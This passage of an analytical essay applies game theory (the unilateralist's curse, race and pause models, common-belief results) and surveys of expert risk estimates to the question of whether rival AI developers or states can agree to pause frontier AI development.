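Disagreement can cause trouble even among people who all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects all of them, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor takes the step if they honestly judge that it would do more good than harm. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will badly misjudge a harmful step and take it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, and the one who did, Thomas Austin, thought that a few could do little harm.

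If the step is harmful and each of N actors wrongly approves of it with probability p, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five actors who are each wrong 10% of the time, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The formula assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same misleading report, the chance could be as low as 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own estimate suggests. They could pool their evidence, insist on a wider margin before acting, or let the group decide. With a majority vote, at least three of the five would have to be wrong, which would cut the chance of a bad decision from 41% to 0.9%. The curse also applies when anyone can block a good step. If a sound treaty needs five signatures and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 41% of the time.

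A race differs from the curse because racers want to win. Two rivals who agreed on a risk of 5% would still race in the four-payoff game, while well-meaning actors who agreed that a step was harmful would not take it. Since one side's prize in that game is the other's loss, anyone who cared equally about both sides would not race at any risk above zero. The curse therefore applies to AI only as far as developers are acting for the general good, as many say they are. It also applies only if it makes no difference who takes the step, so the saviour premium is not really a case of it, although Tan presents it as one.

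The two problems can occur together. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, which could let the least cautious of them determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If each had only a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 52%. But far fewer developers can afford to work at the frontier, so the relevant number is probably closer to five.

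Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but thinks institutions already deal with most cases of it. For example, an over-optimistic drug researcher does little harm because a promising molecule goes through years of trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI belongs to all three.

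Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection to their own principle, this one from history. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the principle. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. It allows that weapons technology calls for more caution, but says that the harms there are widely understood. That is hard to say of advanced AI, because people disagree about how large the harm would be. The world could also have recovered if Semmelweis had been wrong about washing hands, but it might not recover from losing control of AI.

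### Does it matter which side is ahead?

In the four-payoff game the two sides are level, but in a real race the less worried side might be ahead or behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which this matters. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may move up a level in any period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level the technology is safe and sure to work, so a state has good reason to wait unless its rival might get there first. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1 and represents the enmity between the two states.

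In a simplified version of the trailing state's choice, whether it deploys depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys, there is a chance d of disaster and a chance s that nothing happens, after which it loses anyway. If disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e, the level of enmity, then the expected harm is e from waiting and d + se from deploying. The state therefore deploys if d is less than (1 − s)e. With s at 50% and e at 0.3, the cut-off is 15%, so a trailing state that put the danger at 2% would deploy and one that put it at 30% would not. Doubling enmity to 0.6 would double the cut-off to 30%.

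In the full model, the danger is often greatest when a capable state is somewhat behind and hates the thought of losing. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. The trailing state waits if enmity is only moderate, or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. In those cases, the shared risk rises if it catches up.

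Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know the true risks, so their results don't cover disagreement. But the cut-off suggests that the danger is greater when the less worried side is behind. That side then has a strong motive to gamble and knows less about what it is deploying, and its rival may deploy early to finish the race before an accident happens. A complacent leader might also deploy too soon, but it would understand its technology better.

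The model by Roussel and colleagues has a similar implication. In it, deterring the trailing state takes a worse disaster than deterring the leader. If the more worried side leads, position and beliefs both incline it to stop and its rival to continue. If it trails, the two effects partly cancel, and the sides may behave more alike than their estimates of the danger would suggest.

A worried leader has better prospects in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the most advanced system is dangerous, because the disagreement does not matter until the leader's rival catches up. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a system slightly behind the best could still cause a catastrophe.

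American labs are ahead, and Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. China's public statements suggest that it is also more worried than the United States. If so, the less worried side is leading, which on this reasoning is the better arrangement.

Stafford and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about reassuring either state. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the risk from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state can hold off, and above 20% the leader can too. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy their most powerful version at every stage. A report that only lowered their estimates of the risk could have the same effect without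 making deployment any safer.

### What the worried side could pay

If A and B both put the risk at 2%, neither could pay the other to stop racing. Each would want at least 0.80 to give up racing alone, and the one that paid would then want to race even more.

If A puts the danger at 2% and B puts it at 30%, B can pay A to join a pause. A would accept any payment above the 0.80 it could gain by racing alone. B would pay up to 2.70, because it expects to lose that much in a joint race and nothing in a joint pause. At a price of 1.50, A gets 0.70 more than it would by racing alone, and B is 1.20 better off than in a joint race. B also has no reason to break the deal, since it expects to lose 2 by racing alone. The deal is rather like insurance, with B paying a premium to a side that thinks the disaster unlikely. If A's estimate is 2%, B is willing to pay A's minimum price whenever its own estimate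 is above about 8.9%, which includes every estimate above the danger threshold.

A might even accept less than 0.80 to pause. A slightly prefers a joint pause to a joint race, so if B could spot a breach at once and start racing too, A would gain nothing by cheating and might pause without compensation. The 0.80 is the amount needed to deter a side that thinks it could get away with racing alone.

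B also needs to know that A is not taking the money and racing in secret. Suppose A forfeits the payment if caught but suffers no other penalty. To deter A, the payment times the chance of getting caught must then be more than 0.80. With a payment of 1.50, the chance has to be above 53%. With a payment of 2.70, the most B would offer, it has to be about 30%. If inspectors are less likely than that to catch A, no payment B would make is enough.

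The two sides could check how each other's AI chips are used without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how their owner has used them. Because each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a sample of the finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with and inspectors tested one in every thousand made, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. Governments would also have to keep track of powerful chips that lack the processor.

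Tan warns that good monitoring can backfire near the end of a race. A side that sees its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful, but a trailing side that sees its rival is nearly there may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. This is one more reason to worry about a trailing side that sees little danger. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a share of the prize for whoever comes second.

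The payment has to be something that both sides value. Advanced chips would be a poor choice, because they would help A to race. Money or trade concessions might work, and the sides could make part of the payment depend on later evidence about the danger. But A would want the equivalent of four-fifths of what it thinks winning is worth. If A believes that winning would bring lasting dominance, B may be willing to pay that much but unable to raise it. A deal would be harder still with more rivals. If B had to pay 0.80 to each of four unworried developers, the total would be 3.20, more than it would pay to escape the race.

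When each side trusts only its own AI, a payment from one side to the other doesn't help, because each would gain 0.50 by building alone. Each could instead leave a deposit with a third party that it would lose by racing. Any deposit above 0.50 would make a joint pause stable, and one above 2.35 would stop a side from racing even if its rival did. Tan suggests a developer should forfeit such a deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, rather than for causing a catastrophe, since there might be nobody left to collect it afterward.

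Finally, the two sides need honest estimates to agree on a price, but the prospect of payment gives each a reason to sound less worried than it is. If A's true estimate were 20%, it would be willing to pause without payment, as long as it trusted B to do the same.

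## What if neither side knows what the other believes?

According to Transformer, Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Dario Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." On a different panel, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines Hassabis's two remarks, so that Amodei seems to be agreeing to the pause. In that version, each man knows that the other would stop. But if Transformer's account is right, Hassabis knows only that Amodei would like to go somewhat slower, which someone who saw little danger might also say.

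A side that doesn't know its rival's estimate of the odds has to guess what the rival will do. How sure it needs to be of that guess depends on how worried it is about losing control.

### How much trust a pause needs

Take the four-payoff game again, with a prize W of 1 and a disaster cost D of 9, and let r be the probability that A gives to B pausing. If B races, A does better by (1 − q)W if it races too. If B pauses, racing still brings A that (1 − q)W, but it also creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, at an expected cost of qD. So racing has an advantage that A can count on and a cost that arises only if B pauses. A should pause when r × qD is at least (1 − q)W. The lowest r at which A is willing to pause is its required trust:

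r* = (1 − q)W / (qD)

| A's risk estimate (q) | Required trust (r*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 60% | 7% |

If A puts the danger at the 10% threshold, it will pause only if it is certain that B will too. Below the threshold, A won't pause even then. A side that puts the danger at 15% must be at least 63% sure that its rival will pause, while a side that puts it at 30% needs to be only 26% sure. The more alarmed side accepts a greater risk that its rival will race because it expects to gain more from a joint pause.

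### How doubt spreads

Suppose each side knows only that the other's estimate of the risk of losing control is between 0 and 30%, with every figure equally likely. The estimates are independent, so neither side can infer the other's from its own. Two thirds of possible rivals have estimates above 10% and would keep a pause if they were sure the other side would too.

But the other third will race whatever happens, so the chance that a rival pauses is at most 67%. That is too low for any side that puts the risk of losing control below 14.3%, so those sides race as well. Their racing lowers the chance of a pause further, and sides with higher estimates that had not been worried about their rival begin to doubt it will pause.

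| Sides now sure to race | Best remaining chance that a rival pauses |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 67% |
| Below 14.3% | 52% |
| Below 17.5% | 42% |
| Below 21.1% | 30% |
| Below 27.1% | 10% |
| All of them | 0% |

A side that sees a 10% chance of its rival pausing would pause only if it put the danger of losing control above 54%, and no side does. So every side races, including one that puts the danger at 30% and would have paused given a 26% chance that its rival would too. In 44% of possible pairings, both sides think the danger is high enough that they would have kept a joint pause if they had known each other's beliefs.

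If the estimates instead range evenly from 0 to 100%, only a tenth of possible rivals are sure to race. If the other 90% pause, pausing is worthwhile for any side with an estimate above 11.0%. Repeating the argument raises the cutoff until it stops at 1/9, or about 11.1%. A side at that cutoff needs to be 89% sure that its rival will pause, and 89% of possible rivals have higher estimates. If every side above the cutoff pauses, both sides pause 79% of the time. Everyone racing is also an equilibrium, because no side wants to be the only one to pause.

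The wider range contains fewer committed racers, but that is only part of the reason. Suppose that a third of possible rivals put the danger at 5% and the other two thirds put it at 30%. There are as many committed racers as in the first example, yet a pause is now stable, because the worried sides need only a 26% chance that their rival will pause, and the chance is 67%. Doubt spreads through sides that are each slightly more worried than the last, so it can't spread here, where nobody's estimate falls between 5% and 30%.

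The collapse can also be sudden. If estimates of the danger range evenly from 0 to 36%, there is still an equilibrium in which each side pauses if its estimate is above 20%, and both pause about a fifth of the time. If the top of the range falls to 35%, that equilibrium disappears. This can happen even if neither government changes its own estimate, because a change in what each thinks the other might believe is enough.

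Revealing just one side's estimate would fix much of this. Suppose estimates again range from 0 to 30%, and A's becomes common knowledge while B's stays hidden. If A's estimate is above 14.3%, the 67% chance that B's is above 10% is enough for A to pause. B can work this out, so it also pauses if its own estimate is above 10%. A joint pause is then possible 35% of the time, compared with 44% if both estimates were known and never if both were hidden. But this requires A's estimate to become common knowledge, and A announcing a number might not achieve that.

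### Arms races and what talk can do

This example closely resembles the model of arms races in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004). Two states each decide whether to build new weapons. Each state's cost of arming is known only to itself and is independent of the other's. Nearly all states would prefer that neither armed, but a few have costs so low that they would arm even against a peaceful neighbour. Baliga and Sjöström credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a small suspicion that the other state is one of these few can grow as each state considers the other's suspicion. They work out when this leads every state to arm.

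Let d be the harm to a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms, and F(c) the share of states whose cost of arming is below c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, all states arm in the only equilibrium, however few wanted to at the start. Costs spread evenly over their range always meet this condition. Suppose that d is 10, that costs range from 0 to 8, and that arming alone brings a gain of 0.1. Only 1.25% of states would arm against a peaceful neighbour. But fear of those states leads every state with a cost below 0.22 to arm, which in turn leads every state with a cost below 0.38 to arm, and so on until all states arm.

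Doubt about the rival is less likely to cause a race in the four-payoff game. If estimates are spread evenly from zero upward, doubt leads both sides to race only when more than about 28% of possible rivals have estimates below the danger threshold. This is because a side that loses the AI race in this game loses only as much as it could have won, whereas a state caught unarmed in the arms race just described loses a hundred times what it could gain by arming alone.

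If the two states simply told each other that they were peaceful, economists would call it cheap talk, because the statements carry no penalty and bind nobody. Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk is especially weak in a stag hunt. Each state wants its rival to stay unarmed, even if it plans to arm itself, so each has a reason to say it is peaceful whether or not that is true.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk lets some states avoid arming. Each state announces that it is either a dove or a hawk. Normal states, which find arming expensive, say "dove". So do very tough states, which intend to arm and hope to find their neighbour unprepared. Fairly tough states, which mainly want to match the other side, say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each has learned that the other is willing to match it. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both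 arm. If both say "dove", only the very tough states arm.

This odd arrangement stops doubt from spreading, just as the lack of intermediate estimates does in the example with 5% and 30%. The fairly tough states are the ones that spread doubt. Once they have identified themselves as hawks, a normal state that hears "dove" knows its rival is either normal or very tough. If very tough states are rare enough, the normal state can trust the message, and talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

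Baliga and Sjöström see both sincere and insincere doves in history. They read Britain's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 as sincere, though Germany answered as a hawk and the battleship race continued. They see Hitler as an insincere dove when he signed the 1935 naval accord, and suggest that both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty.

Hassabis's and Amodei's statements at Davos would count as "dove" messages. In this equilibrium, both the most and the least worried developers send this message, so it helps only if everyone already believes that unworried developers are rare. The theorem gives no guarantee when a third of possible rivals would race regardless, as in the example with estimates from 0 to 30%. People who use the same dovish language can also want different things. In July 2026, staff of several competing labs signed a statement asking Washington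 to support tools for "pacing" AI, and a watchdog group called the agreement striking. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause."

### When each side almost knows

The two sides' estimates in these examples were unrelated. Real rivals study the same technology, so a side that finds it dangerous has some reason to expect that its rival will too. A little doubt about what the rival believes might then seem to do little harm.

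Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, constructed a case in which uncertainty about the other side's beliefs has a large effect. This version uses the four payoffs. The danger is either 5% or 15%, and only A's engineers find out which. If it is 15%, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each side can see how many messages its own computer sent.

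Suppose the chance of the lower danger, 5%, is 51% before any messages are sent, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If B receives nothing, it is 99% sure that the danger is 5%, so it races. Suppose A has sent its message and heard nothing back. Either the message or B's reply was lost. B replies only if the message arrives, so a lost message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case B races. A can therefore be at most 49.75% sure that B will pause. At a danger of 15%, A needs to be 63% sure of that to pause itself, so it races too.

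B can reason the same way. If it has received A's message, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more, it is in the position A was just in, so it races too. The same argument applies to every further message. After fifty confirmations, both sides know the danger is 15%, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still race. Laboratory experiments can test how far real people carry such reasoning.

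If the higher danger is 20%, a side needs to be only 44% sure, so 49.75% is enough. A can then pause whenever it learns of the danger, and B can pause whenever it receives at least one e-mail.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines the concept that separates these cases. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Common knowledge is roughly the case where p is 100%. However many e-mails arrive, they can make the higher danger common p-belief only for values of p up to just under 50%.

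To pause, rivals need common belief at a level that matches the trust they require, not full common knowledge. The more alarmed they are, the lower that level is. The examples with hidden estimates fit this. When estimates range from 0 to 100%, any side above 11.1% sees an 89% chance that its rival is also above 11.1%, which is exactly what the least worried of these sides requires. When estimates range from 0 to 30%, no cutoff has this property.

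Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied a more natural source of doubt than a lost e-mail. In their model, which they called a global game, each player measures the situation with a small private error. As the errors shrink towards zero, each player has to choose the risk-dominant action, which is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to take either action.

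In the four-payoff game, pausing passes this test only if required trust is 50% or less, which happens when q is at least 2W/(2W + D), or 18.2%. Even tiny errors matter. Suppose both sides measure the same danger with small errors, and each would pause only if its reading were above some cutoff. A side whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff can't tell whether its rival's reading is higher or lower, so it gives the rival an even chance of pausing. If the cutoff were 12%, that side would need to be 81% sure that its rival would pause, so it would rather race, and the cutoff would have to rise. It would keep rising until an even chance was enough, at 18.2%.

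Two governments could keep a joint pause if they both relied on one published figure between 10% and 18.2%, but not if each relied on a private figure in that range, even if the two figures differed by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) uses the same reasoning to explain why markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. Traders learn little about the economy from the announcement, but they learn that all the other traders have heard it too.

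Carlsson and van Damme's argument yields a single outcome only if, as Morris and Shin explain, each of the two choices has some chance of being a player's best one whatever the other player does. In the four-payoff game, some rivals would race regardless, but none would pause regardless. An estimate above 18.2% therefore makes a joint pause possible but not certain, and racing remains an equilibrium at any level of danger.

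### Why the fear of losing matters after all

The harm from losing the race has no effect on whether a pause can last if each side is sure of the other's estimate of the odds of losing control, but it does have an effect if there is even a little private doubt about those estimates.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish two motives for war. The predatory motive is what a state would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. The preemptive motive is what it would gain by attacking a neighbour about to attack. If both states know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive affects whether peace can last. If each has a slightly different private assessment of that value, peace between equals survives only when the two motives add up to less than zero.

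In the four-payoff game, the predatory motive is (1 − q)W − qD and the preemptive motive is (1 − q)W. Their sum is negative when q is above 18.2%, the same figure as in the global game. If losing the race costs 3 instead of 1, the danger threshold stays at 10%, but the estimate of danger above which a joint pause can survive private doubt rises to 25%. If losing cost nothing, that estimate would fall to 14.3%. So a politician who dwells on how terrible a rival's victory would be makes a pause harder to keep, while a treaty that compensates the loser makes it easier.

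Chassang and Padro i Miquel draw a similar conclusion about peacekeepers. If everyone knows what peace is worth, promising to intervene later weakens deterrence by making war less painful. If each side is privately unsure what peace is worth, the promise can help keep the peace, because a state that expects rescue has less reason to strike first.

Their most interesting result is that better weapons can make war either more or less likely. Such weapons make a war worse for the attacker, which weakens the predatory motive, but they also make it worse to suffer a surprise attack, which can strengthen the preemptive one. Under private doubt, moderately destructive weapons such as semi-automatic guns may therefore make war more likely, while extremely destructive ones such as nuclear bombs usually deter it. An AI catastrophe in the four-payoff game does a side the same harm whether or not that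 side joined the race, so it adds nothing to the preemptive motive. Raising D from 9 to 99 lowers the estimate needed from 18.2% to about 2%.

Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. When each side's doubts are hidden from the other, a much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack, and its weaker neighbour has little to gain by launching one. Peace may then hold where two equals would have fought, as long as the weaker state keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. A clear lead in AI could have the same effect, though models of unequal racers suggest that a trailing side may also be more willing to gamble.

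### Seeing the other side stop

So far each side has chosen once, without seeing what the other did. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at a steady speed, and each can stop at any moment but cannot restart. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm's profits depend on both firms' progress, and a disaster would permanently end those profits. Unlike in that model, the hazard comes from developing new technology rather than from using existing technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

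With perfect monitoring, and with common knowledge that both firms are rational, there is a limit to how far the race can go. A firm is most optimistic about the profits from continuing if it assumes that its rival's technology will stop advancing. Even this firm would eventually stop, when the hazard outgrew the proportional gain in profit from further progress. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, once alone at the frontier, will want to stop immediately too.

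The firms also never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Competition makes them take more risk, but only up to a limit. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about 49% per unit of time. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, and two rivals would never go beyond about 3.5.

The ceiling can fail when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh treat the delay as random and measure monitoring by the detection rate, so a rate of 2 means an average delay of half a unit of time. In their main numerical example, the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1 and face a constant hazard of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is greater than the gain from the outset, so both firms would stop immediately with perfect monitoring. A firm can expect the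 following, in multiples of its current profit per unit of time:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.00 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now and its rival never does | 0.74 |

The value of stopping first lies between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon the rival finds out. It overtakes the 1.18 from racing when the detection rate reaches 1/15, an average delay of 15 units of time. Since disaster strikes after one unit on average, the news would then have only about a 6% chance of arriving in time. That is enough, because a joint stop is worth so much more than anything else. Below that rate, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, even though both firms would love to stop together and each knows that the other would. (Stopping together remains an equilibrium too.)

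Above 1/15, the firms always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second can improve its product while its rival stands still. Economists call this a war of attrition. It is short when monitoring is fast. At a detection rate of 100, outlasting the rival is worth about 0.075, and two firms that both keep racing lose that much in a hundredth of a unit of time. The amount by which the frontier overshoots the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

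If the firms agree that the hazard is larger, they can make do with monitoring that has a lower detection rate.

### A rival who may never stop

All of this assumes that each firm knows its rival would like to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will race for ever, whatever it sees. They called a firm's confidence that its rival is not a crazy type "trust" in their July draft and "perceived rationality" in the August version.

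One can also read the rival that never stops as a sane firm that sees little danger, though the paper does not make this interpretation. In the model everyone knows the hazard, so firms cannot disagree about it. But a worried firm cares about what its rival will do, and a rival whose estimate of the hazard is well below its danger threshold would carry on just as a crazy one would. The interpretation fits less well if the rival can be persuaded, since a complacent firm might stop after an accident or accept payment to stop, and a crazy one never would.

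The suspicion gives the firms two ways to stop. They can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. To stop together, each firm must resist the temptation to keep racing while it waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped. To stop first, a firm must think it likely enough that a rational rival will find out and follow before disaster strikes. Faster monitoring makes stopping first more attractive, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation.

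This leads to three zones of trust, where trust is the probability that the rival is rational. In the low zone, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. In the middle zone, they can stop together immediately, but they can also race forever. In the high zone, rational firms may still fail to stop, but the chance that both race forever has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust rises. The boundaries below follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for the same numerical example.

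| Detection rate | Low zone | Middle zone | High zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Below 7.3% | 7.3% to 25.9% | Above 25.9% |
| 0.5 | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | Above 17.4% |
| 1 | Below 11.1% | none | Above 11.1% |
| 2 | Below 7.9% | none | Above 7.9% |

Two firms that each give the other an 8.3% chance of being rational (odds of 0.09) are in the middle zone at a detection rate of 0.3 and can agree to stop together. At 0.5 and at 1 they are in the low zone, and both race until disaster. At 2 they are in the high zone. As monitoring improves, they lose the ability to coordinate at a detection rate of about 0.43 and regain it at about 1.79.

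If the firms have agreed on a date to stop, a firm that keeps to it gets 10 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if not, for an expected payoff of 1.51. A firm that secretly races on until it confirms that its rival has stopped gets 1.18 if the rival never stops. If the rival does stop, it gets 4.44 at a detection rate of 0.3, for an expected payoff of 1.45, so it does better to keep the agreement. At a detection rate of 0.5, confirmation comes sooner and it gets 5.45, for an expected payoff of 1.53, so it does better to race on until it has confirmation. The other firm reasons the same way, so neither stops, because each is waiting for confirmation that the other has.

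At a detection rate of 2, a firm no longer needs its rival to keep to a stopping date. If the firm stops first, a rational rival will notice soon enough to make stopping first worth 6.27. A rival that never stops is much more likely, and the average over both cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.20, just above the 1.18 from racing.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) described the lesson of the July draft as "trust, but verify". That is good advice for firms in the high zone, but it could be bad advice in the middle zone, where the agreement holds only because verifying takes too long to be worth waiting for. If rivals barely trusted each other, a treaty that made inspections a little faster could leave them worse off than one with slow or very fast inspections.

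If a firm doubts its rival's rationality too much, no amount of monitoring makes it sensible to stop first. In this example, the firm must give its rival at least a 4.7% chance of being rational, even with instant detection. Above the boundary, more trust helps a lot. At a detection rate of 2, a firm that gives its rival a 20% chance of being rational can expect two rational firms to race for ever at most about 12% of the time.

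These levels of trust are much lower than the 63% that a side putting the danger at 15% needs in the four-payoff game, mostly because racing in this example is close to suicidal. With a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race, so even a small chance of a joint stop justifies a large risk. In the four-payoff game, a side that put the danger at 60% would need only 7% trust to pause. Firms that thought the hazard was only slightly greater than the gain from racing would need much more trust.

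Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm can't start again after it stops. Real companies can restart a training run within days. If firms in the model could restart, stopping first would be less risky, because a firm could resume if its rival didn't stop too. But stopping would also be less convincing, because the rival couldn't be sure the firm would stay stopped.

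## Why do estimates differ, and why does talking not settle it?

Governments have reasons to hide how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. Most researchers and forecasters have fewer, yet their estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Secrecy can't be the only cause, because people who have argued the matter openly mostly still disagree widely so far.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

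*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers for which full results are available. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, forecast disasters and tried to persuade each other. Both results are now old, but the institute also runs a standing panel of experts. The 2026 figures below come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

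| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
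| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The two medians from 2023 are odd because losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together. Grace and colleagues put the questions to different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the median answer from 5% to 10%, which is exactly the danger threshold in the four-payoff game. Individual answers varied even more. At least a quarter of those asked about control answered 29% or higher.

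Estimates also differ because people mean different things by "catastrophe". In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. By "catastrophe", the MIT panel meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while the institute meant the death of about 800 million people.

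"P(doom)", the figure AI leaders often give in interviews, is even vaguer. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction, next to the expert panel's 2% by 2050. If he meant something broader, the gap between his view and the panel's is smaller than it looks.

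People can also give different figures for the overall risk while agreeing on how dangerous each pace of progress would be. Suppose two officials both accept the expert panel's medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If one thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and the other thinks it is 75% likely, they will put the overall risk at 4% and 8%. The figure for rapid progress is more relevant to the race game, because q is the chance of disaster if somebody builds advanced AI. However, that figure covers misuse and war as well as loss of control.

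Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject, using nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Their median estimate before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, and much of the difference probably reflects who chose to attend.

One recent survey asked nearly the same question that players face in the race game. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security specialists, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 111 people took part between late April and mid-July 2026. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate to keep pursuing global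 AI leadership. That puts them at or above their own danger thresholds in the game, so most of them should prefer a joint pause to winning alone.

That is better evidence than a probability alone, because it takes into account how each person views the prize. But these people don't decide American policy, and the survey's backer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence. A retired general and the think tank's head add, in the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), that the specialists could not agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. A matching survey of Chinese officers would be very useful but hard to run.

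### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. Over eight weeks they read background papers, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

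During the discussions, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. If two governments had held these views, one would have been below the 10% threshold and the other above it both before and after the discussions, so they would have raced in either case.

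Each group could summarize the other's case well, so the participants do not seem to have misunderstood each other. They also agreed on a good deal. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

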